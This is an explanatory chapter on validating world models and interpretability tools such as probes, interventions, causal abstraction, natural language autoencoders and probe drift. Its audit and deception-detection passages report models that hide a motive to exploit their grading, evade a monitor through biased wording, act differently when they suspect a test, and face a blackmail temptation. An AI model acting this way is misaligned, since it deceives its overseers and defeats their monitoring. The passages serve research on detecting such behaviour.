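*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* adds that poor performance on a test may not reflect everything a network has learned. It argues that anyone who denies that a model has a robust world model needs either evidence from inside the network or a reason to think that the test drew out its full ability. For a release decision, however, the developer has to show that the representation is valid, so a failed test is enough reason to hold the cart back. An engineer who wants to repair the fault still needs to find out what the network computes. The inductive bias probe gives only limited help with this, because it examines copies that have been trained further, while the cart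 would run on the original.

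## Reading and altering the model's internal state

Engineers can also examine the network that will run on the cart, without retraining it, by recording its internal activity. Checking the cart's claim requires this because, according to one row, raising the load in the latent state by 300 kg lengthens the predicted full-force stopping distance by 375 ± 60 mm. To check that row, an engineer has to find how the network's activity represents the load, change that representation, and rule out other causes of any change in the forecast.

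### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a feature of the world from another model's internal activity. The engineer runs the cart's network on recordings of drives with weighed loads, saves the latent state at each moment, and fits separate probes for position, heading and load. The network itself stays fixed. In the simplest kind of probe, the estimate is a weighted sum of the numbers z₁, z₂, … in the latent state:

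estimated load = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A high score can come from the probe's own learning instead of the network's. Suppose a probe only has to tell whether the load is above or below 300 kg, and gets 92 per cent right on held-out moments, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The recordings cover 200 trips, each with a constant load, and the held-out moments come from those same trips. The engineer now sets a *control task*, a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced for language models in 2019. The engineer tosses a coin for each trip to label all its moments "heavy" or "light", then trains the same kind of probe on these random labels. Suppose this probe gets 80 per cent right.

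The coin tosses are unrelated to the load, so the probe must be recognising individual trips, perhaps by their routes, and memorising their labels. A probe that recognised the trip 60 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise would score 80 per cent. It would score the same on the real labels even if the latent state contained nothing about the load, so memorising could account for 80 of the original 92 percentage points.

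The control score shows only that the probe could have memorised the real labels. A weaker probe that scored 88 per cent on real labels and 54 per cent on random ones would be better evidence, despite its lower score, because the gap is 34 points. Holding out whole trips also helps, since memorised labels are useless on a new trip.

The engineer should also train the probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The copy's activity depends on the wheel counts and commands it receives, which already contain information about the load. If a probe scores 85 per cent on the untrained copy, most of the 92 per cent was available before the network had learned anything.

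Even if it passes these controls, a heavy-or-light probe cannot test the claim, which requires estimating the load to within 50 kg. The final probe has to estimate the load in kilograms. It has to be tested separately on empty, half-full and full carts, and on drives where the aisle gives no clue to the weight, because a probe that relies on the aisle fails once the stock moves.

### Changing the state and watching the forecast

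A probe may be able to read a load that has no influence on the forecast, as happened with nesting depth in the bracket-processing networks. Researchers can test for that influence with an *internal intervention*, a deliberate change to a model's internal activity.

In the best-known early example, published in 2023, a team that included Viégas and Wattenberg trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then trained probes to read the colour of each tile from the network's activity. They altered the activity until the probes' reading of a tile flipped. The network's predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards that no real game could reach.

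*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites this as a case where the network stores the board in a non-linear form, which a weighted sum cannot read. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that a weighted sum works well if the probe looks for "the current player's tile" and "the opponent's tile" instead of "black" and "white". A probe can therefore fail because the engineer chose the wrong variable. The cart's network, for example, might store the distance to the next turn rather than the position on the floor plan.

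These experiments altered the next prediction, but a cart has to predict two seconds ahead, and an edit that works at first may fade or spoil the rest of the rollout. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether a single edit can redirect a whole rollout. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary forward, to predict two discs that move and collide in a box. Its latent state has 192 numbers. The edits were requests such as "make disc A move faster to the right", and the procedure had four steps:

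1. Show the network the changed speed through its normal inputs, and check that it predicts the new path correctly. If it can't, a failed edit would reveal nothing about the editing method.
2. Record how the latent state differs with and without the changed speed, for 1,024 training examples, and find the few directions that account for most of the difference.
3. Fit a simple formula that takes the discs' current state and the requested change, and gives the amount to add along each direction.
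4. Apply the edit once to new examples, then let the network predict 12 steps with no further observations or edits.

Editing one or two directions was not enough, but editing four was. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure, with every setting fixed, on three newly trained networks. It met all the requirements in two, but in the third it succeeded in only 71 per cent of the cases without a collision, which was too few. Random changes of the same size did not produce the requested paths, and neither did edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time.

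Rollouts after edits to position met the accuracy requirement in all three networks tested, but so did rollouts with a random change or no change at all. The shifts were apparently too small to push an unedited forecast outside the accepted error. The edits also failed the comparison with edits to the wrong disc. Yet the latent state must contain the discs' positions, because the network predicts them for 12 steps from that state alone. A latent state can therefore contain information that a given method cannot selectively edit. Liu and Chen do not conclude that editing position is impossible.

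They also found that the four directions can be used to change the network's state but do not store the speed. They estimated that one step after an edit, only 2 to 3 per cent of its effect remained in those directions, and the rest had spread through the other numbers in the state. An engineer who edits the cart's load and then looks for the change in the same place might wrongly conclude that it had vanished.

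For the cart, the engineer can adopt the same controls and write down the expected results before making any edit:

| Change to the latent state | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|
| Raise the load by 300 kg before a full-force stop from 1.5 m/s | The predicted stop lengthens by 315 to 435 mm, and the policy brakes earlier |
| Raise the load by 300 kg before a gentle stop | The predicted path hardly changes, because the speed controller applies whatever force is needed |
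| Make no change | The forecast stays the same |
| Add a random change of the same size | The predicted stop changes by much less than 315 mm |
| Make a change of the same size to the heading | The predicted path turns, and the stopping distance stays the same |

Without the last three rows, a network that lengthens its forecast after any disturbance would pass.

### A change that works for the wrong reason

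An edit can pass such tests without showing how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which examines *patching*, or copying part of a network's activity from one run into another.

Suppose two of the numbers in the cart's latent state are a and b. The first rises from 0 for an empty cart to 2 for a full one, but no later part of the network reads it. The second strongly affects the predicted stop, but it stays at 0 in every normal drive. An engineer who searches for the direction with the greatest effect might find the diagonal:

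c = (a + b) / √2

This combination, c, is 0 for an empty cart and √2 for a full one, so it seems to encode the load. The engineer copies the full cart's value of c into the empty cart's state and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. This moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and because b is now 1, the model predicts a longer stop. The combination passes both the probe and the intervention tests, although in normal driving neither number carries any information about the load to the forecast.

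The remedy is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers read. In this example, that part is b, which is 0 in both drives, so copying it changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that patching only the part that can affect the output removed the effect, which they consider a convincing reason to distrust the original result.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this diagnosis, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation in terms of a network's components does not always take precedence over one in terms of directions. A network can properly represent the load across two numbers. The engineer can distinguish this from the faulty case by checking whether the numbers that affect the forecast also vary with the load in ordinary drives.

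### When the map does all the work

Researchers often describe a network's computation as a short algorithm. For the cart, the algorithm might be "add 200 kg to the load, multiply by the square of the speed, and divide by 1,800". *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether such a description is correct. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing an internal state has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

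The usual experiment swaps values between runs. For example, a vehicle might make two drives at 1.5 metres per second, one with a 100 kg load and one with 400 kg. The algorithm predicts stopping distances of 375 mm and 750 mm. The researcher uses the map to find the network activity that represents the load in the second drive, and copies it into the first. If the network implements the algorithm, its forecast for the first drive should rise to 750 mm. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

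Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which maps between internal states and the algorithm's variables the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, essentially any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. One of their main assumptions is that different inputs always produce different internal states. A complex enough map can then identify the exact input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's variables from it, even if the network never computes them. The other is that every output is reachable from each layer, so the map can also give an internal state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

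Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps, although they could not do the task. With a linear map, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

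The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a variable that a large pretrained language model both uses and stores non-linearly, but that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way. The cart's network is also recurrent, so failing to find the load with a linear map would not prove that the network ignores it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a representation, with linear maps that cannot amplify a signal.

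Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so testing on new kinds of input should expose some empty matches. But their random language models passed on held-out sentences, so testing on more sentences of the same kind is not enough. An engineer can also repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the cart's network. If the method finds the stopping algorithm there too, its success on the trained network means little.

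Even a restricted map may leave several explanations standing. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found multiple answers at every stage of the search:

- Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour.
- One part could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network.
- One algorithm could match different regions of a network's activity.

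*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that agreement under interventions is not enough to locate a variable inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic response, which is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let someone control it. This suits the cart, because the claim about it does not require a unique explanation of the network. But rival explanations can agree in every test and still differ in conditions that were not tested. The network might forecast stops from the load, or from how hard the motor worked when the cart last sped up. These two explanations agree when the motor is fresh and can differ when it weakens. An engineer who has written down both can compare them by testing the network on recordings from a cart with a weak motor.

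### Translating activity into sentences

Every method so far needs someone to name the variable first, so none of them would find a brake-temperature signal nobody had thought of. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) start from the model's internal activity and describe it in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). NLAs work on large language models, which also act on the world when they run code or operate other software.

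An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation, the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces at one point in a text, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

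loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer tries several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

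They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. That is impressive for a few paragraphs of text, but the unexplained variance could include the information that matters. If the load accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the cart's latent state, a description that omitted it could still score 0.95.

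Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbalizer's text at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to write. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, though some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

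Adding a "mouse" signal could simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model plans its rhymes. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, with a note that even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without mentioning which number to give, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something that led to the answer. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

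### Use in an audit, and false details

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

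In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

In both cases, the description supplied a hypothesis and other evidence tested it. This testing is needed because the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text are more often true.

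Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. Some unsupported claims may be true, since an activation may hold an inference that the text doesn't state, but many are plainly wrong. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three other names.

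The same descriptions were still useful, since another language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly constant. Neither result suggests that more training of this kind will eliminate these errors.

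Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation, which a false sentence can do as well as a true one. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "the cart is carrying books" whenever the load was 500 kg, the reconstructor could learn to turn "books" into the activation for 500 kg. The reconstruction would then be perfect even if the cart was carrying tins.

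Tests with known answers give a mixed picture of how useful the descriptions are:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit faults in its own grading while hiding this. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably managed.
- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a small language model was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. All their test scores rose early in NLA training. Two of them, including one for naming the method behind a mathematical answer, later fell while reconstruction kept improving.
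- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether NLAs help to predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits its prompt. They did not, and neither did two other tools that read activations.

The last test is closest to what the cart's claim requires. In one of its cases, a model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activity, so the result is not evidence against internal interventions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which does use interventions, found that reconstructing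 an activation more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

An engineer can check a probe's reading of the load against a platform scale, but no such instrument exists for a language model's belief that it is taking a test. That belief matters because it can change how the model behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to use NLAs to detect it when the model does not express it. They could not check the readings against the truth, so they changed things that ought to raise or lower the belief and checked whether the readings rose or fell as expected.

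They took 50 random points from each of the model's responses and counted the response as "aware" if the description at any point referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Test scenarios or real use | Readings were above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. In real programming sessions, the reading was 4 per cent |
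| An internal signal for "this is a test", raised or lowered | The readings rose and fell with the signal on all six tests in the main experiment |
| The wording of test questions, made more realistic | Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

This is a reasonable way to validate a measure of something hidden, and the three results together are stronger evidence than any one alone, but each has another possible explanation. A verbalizer that merely recognised exam-style wording would give higher readings on tests and lower ones after the rewriting, whatever the model believed. The internal signal came from comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't. Raising that signal made the verbalizer mention tests, which shows that it can detect the signal but leaves open whether the signal is the model's belief that it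 is being tested. If it is, lowering the signal should make the model act during a test as it does in real use, so observing its behaviour could help settle the question.

The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many points the researchers sample. A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent over 50 points corresponds to about 0.08 per cent per point, if the points are independent. With 500 points per response, the same per-point rate would flag about a third of all responses. Sampling can also miss the model's belief that it is being tested. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA readings indicated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

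### Why deception is harder to label

The difficulty is greater for detectors of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that measuring such a detector's accuracy requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and that such examples are lacking. They mean *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example therefore requires knowing the system's beliefs and goals, which is much of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

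Labels can go wrong in three ways. The first is mistaking a reflex for a strategy. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

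Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One test casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about. When the President asked whether there had been a breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The reply may therefore not count as deception, because an author who invents a lying character is not deceiving anyone.

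A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt really changed the model's belief, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and labelling it a lie would give the detector a mislabelled training example.

Some researchers take their labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, but a detector tested this way might respond only to deception the model puts into words. Looking for any statement the model believes to be false avoids questions about its goals, but still requires knowing its beliefs. Smith and colleagues recommend placing the model in closely related situations where it should hold different beliefs, and checking whether its behaviour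 changes accordingly. A reflex would not change, whereas a poker player would stop bluffing if the opponent could see the cards.

The cart's claim avoids most of this trouble because it concerns position, heading and load, which instruments can measure. Engineers who can choose how to word a claim should prefer measurable variables like these.

### A correct reading of an incorrect state

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes three questions about each claim in a description of an activation: whether it is true of the activation, whether it describes the model's later computation, and whether it is true of the world. The paper evaluates only the first. Probes and internal interventions can address the first two by establishing what a network encodes and uses, but the third requires a measurement from outside the network.

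A false representation can pass every internal check. In the cart example, the engineers calculated the training loads from a motor force that was too high, so the network represents every total mass as 11 per cent more than it is. If an engineer then trains a probe on properly weighed loads, the probe learns to correct for the constant error and reports each load accurately. It also passes the control task and outperforms the untrained-network baseline.

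Next, the engineer uses the probe's scale to raise the represented load by 300 kg. This raises the represented mass by 333 kg and lengthens the predicted full-force stop by 417 mm, which is within the claim's range of 315 to 435 mm. Random changes of the same size have little effect, as they should. However, the network's predicted stopping distance for a full cart is 11 cm too long, which is more than the claim allows. The engineer would find this error by measuring one real stop with a tape.

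## Checking that the representation keeps its meaning

An engineer who finds the load in the cart's latent state knows what a pattern of activity means in one version of the network, on one set of recordings. But the claim about the cart covers eight-hour shifts and two-second forecasts, and it must be checked again whenever someone retrains the network. The engineer therefore also needs to know whether the pattern means the same thing hours into a shift, several steps into a rollout, and in the next version of the network.

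The engineer can run these checks without driving the cart, by replaying stored recordings through the network and comparing its activity in two situations where the load should look the same. Often the engineer doesn't need to know the true load, as long as nobody added or removed a crate in between. This makes stability easy to test, but passing the test doesn't show that the load entry is accurate, because an entry stuck at 300 kg would also pass.

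| What might change the meaning | What to measure | What to compare | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The error of a fixed probe | The same weighed load after different earlier trips | The error depends on the earlier trips |
| A rollout | How much of an edit to the load survives at each step | Rollouts with and without the edit | The edit fades although no crate has left the cart |
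| A new random start | Forecasts for the same commands, and the share of internal features that match | Networks that differ only in their random start | The networks forecast different stops |
| An update | The fixed probe's error in kilograms | The same recordings, replayed through the old and new networks | The error exceeds 50 kg |

### Meanings that reverse during a conversation

The clearest evidence that a representation can change its meaning within a single run comes from language models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly the largest, with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model yes/no questions with the answers already filled in, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by "No". They recorded the model's activity as it processed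 each answer and trained a linear probe on that activity to predict whether the answer was factual. They used 90 per cent of a set of general questions to train the probe and held out the rest.

To summarise how well the probe separates true answers from false ones, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. The sum runs over all the questions. Two questions with invented scores show how the margin can turn negative:

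| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −0.8 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −1.5, even though the probe still ranks the answers to question 2 correctly. An engineer should therefore look at each question as well as the total. The margin also stays the same when a shift affects all answers equally, because the shift cancels in each difference.

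In a warm-up test, a user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples with false answers follow. After this prompt, the probe rated false answers to held-out science questions as more factual than true ones, and the model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The probe may always have tracked the answer expected in context, which is usually the true one, rather than truth itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both cases.

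The new probe also reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, but its accuracy on general questions was still 95 per cent.

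Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. When they replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings flipped as the speaker changed. Asking the model for a science-fiction story had much less effect, even when the story was about a language model that becomes conscious. Model size also seemed to matter, since the reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

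The effect of an internal intervention can also reverse. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity, just before it answers, that predicts a "yes". Pushing the activity along this direction made the model say yes more often when there was no earlier conversation, but less often after the chakra conversation. The push worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so an engineer who tests an edit in one long context cannot assume that it will work in another. The study covers only a few conversations, and the researchers took the factuality readings after the model answered, so those readings don't show what caused the answers. The results are still enough to show that a lie detector tested only on short prompts should not be trusted.

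For the cart, a long shift is the equivalent of a long conversation. The engineer can compare recordings of a weighed 300 kg load made after a morning of empty trips with recordings made after a morning of full ones. If a fixed probe reads 290 kg in the first group and 360 kg in the second, the reading depends on the earlier trips, and the 60 kg error exceeds the claim's tolerance.

### Telling drift from adaptation

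Some changes in a representation are correct. The load entry should change when someone adds a crate, and a model should give false answers when the user asks it to play opposite day. The engineer has to check whether a change in the world or the task justifies the new pattern, and whether the rest of the network still uses that pattern correctly.

A probe can also fail for incidental reasons, such as a longer prompt. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on a language model's activity under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on that activity, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt to the task. The drop alone does not show that adaptation reorganised the model's internal representations, because padding of the same length degraded the probe in a similar way. Much of the drop may have had nothing to do with what the model learned from the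 new prompt. The cart's engineer needs the same kind of control, such as recordings of an equally long shift in which nothing relevant changed.

Suppose the probe's readings do change late in a shift. The engineer can weigh the loads, train a second probe on the late recordings, and compare the network's stopping forecasts with stops in those recordings:

| Original probe | New probe | Stopping forecast | Likely explanation |
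|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The load changed and the representation followed it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The pattern moved and the later layers read it correctly, so only the probe is out of date |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The pattern moved but the later layers still read the old one |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The network has lost track of the load |

Only the last two rows describe a network that might brake badly, but the second row still matters to anyone who uses the probe as an alarm.

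### Directions that move during a rollout

The change made by an edit can also shift direction in the representation because of simple physics. Suppose an engineer edits a latent state that stores only the cart's position and speed, raising the speed by 0.1 metres per second. The predicted position is then 0.1 metres further on after one second and 0.2 metres after two. The edit keeps its full effect, since the predicted speed is still 0.1 metres per second higher, but the speed direction's share of the squared length of the change falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent after one second and to 0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 20 per cent, after two.

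Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, found the same behaviour in learned world models. They returned to the earlier task with two colliding discs and edits along four directions. To predict where an edit goes, they calculated how the network passes on small changes at each step. If δ₀ is the edit and Jₖ is the matrix that turns a small change at step k into the resulting change at step k + 1, then

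δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁ J₀ δ₀

They applied the same matrices to the original four directions, which gave four new directions at every step. As before, the edit soon left the original directions. In three networks, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the change still lay in them after one step. A random change would have about 2 per cent there, since the latent state has 192 dimensions. The new directions captured 86.9 to 97.4 per cent of the change after one step and 87.8 to 98.3 per cent after twelve.

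Chen and Liu also restarted nine networks from the predicted change partway through a rollout. The networks typically kept between 74 and 103 per cent of the improvement from the original edit. The result held in an LSTM, a second type of recurrent network.

The high capture is not very surprising, because the edit lies entirely within the four original directions. The moving directions must therefore capture it as long as the network responds to it almost linearly. The linear approximation was poor for larger effects. When the researchers used the unedited network's response to tiny changes to predict an edit's effect on the next eight steps, the typical error was between 19 and 116 per cent of the effect, and it was larger when the edit altered a collision. Engineers can use the matrices to find an edit after it has moved, but they still have to run the network to learn what the edit does.

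The engineer should train a probe for each step or recalculate the directions to follow an extra 300 kg through the cart's forecast. If the extra load read from the network still shrinks during a two-second forecast, the network is losing information about the load, which cannot change while the cart brakes.

### Different random starts

Training usually starts from random numbers, so an engineer can repeat it with different ones and see what stays the same. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks used to interpret a model. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of the model's activations by adding up a few of them. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a legal citation or a percentage.

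Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this twice, once comparing the directions that detect the features and once comparing the directions that rebuild them. A feature counted as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in each case. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were still easy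 to interpret, so an interpretable feature may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different initialization.

The size of the autoencoder and the amount of data both affect this result. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match of 93.3 per cent for an autoencoder with only 15 features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one model, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million, although even the smallest amount of data gave nearly as good a reconstruction. They also prove that the features will eventually match if, among other conditions, only one set of features is best. If several sets reconstruct the activity equally well,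 more data need not make the runs agree.

This seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. The features that nearly always reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction of the layer's activity, and removing them did more damage than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same directions in every run. Different sets of features can cover the same directions, just as the cart's network can store position and load as two mixtures.

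Retraining an autoencoder tests the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged, so a feature that vanishes is not evidence that the model is unstable. To test the cart's network, engineers have to retrain the network itself. The study of more than 12,000 image networks found that the random start alone can affect how cleanly a network separates its variables. The cart can tolerate some mixing of variables, so its engineers should compare the retrained networks' forecasts, especially for commands missing from the driving records. If one network forecasts a stopping distance of 70 cm and another forecasts one metre for the same full-force braking, at least one is wrong, and the engineers know to test that command.

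### Old probes on new models

Developers often fine-tune a finished model or compress it to reduce the cost of running it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether existing probes still work after such changes. The study covered 2,520 cases, using two language models and probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information. It measured each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

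After compression, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of cases, depending on the method, compared with 43 to 54 per cent after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still in the models but represented differently.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept working on heavily retrained successors of four language models, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On the main test, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The angle of rotation poorly predicted how well a probe transferred, partly because a linear probe ignores any movement at right angles to its direction.

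The choice of test may account for much of the difference. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of alarming-sounding prompts, some of which are harmless. Duan used the same prompts for one of the four properties, and that probe was the most robust, with large drops in 8 per cent of cases. The probe for personal information had large drops in 57 per cent. Robustness on one property is therefore weak evidence of robustness on another, so an engineer should test the probe for position separately from the probe for load.

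A stable AUC can also hide a failure, because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of a harmful-request probe so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem.

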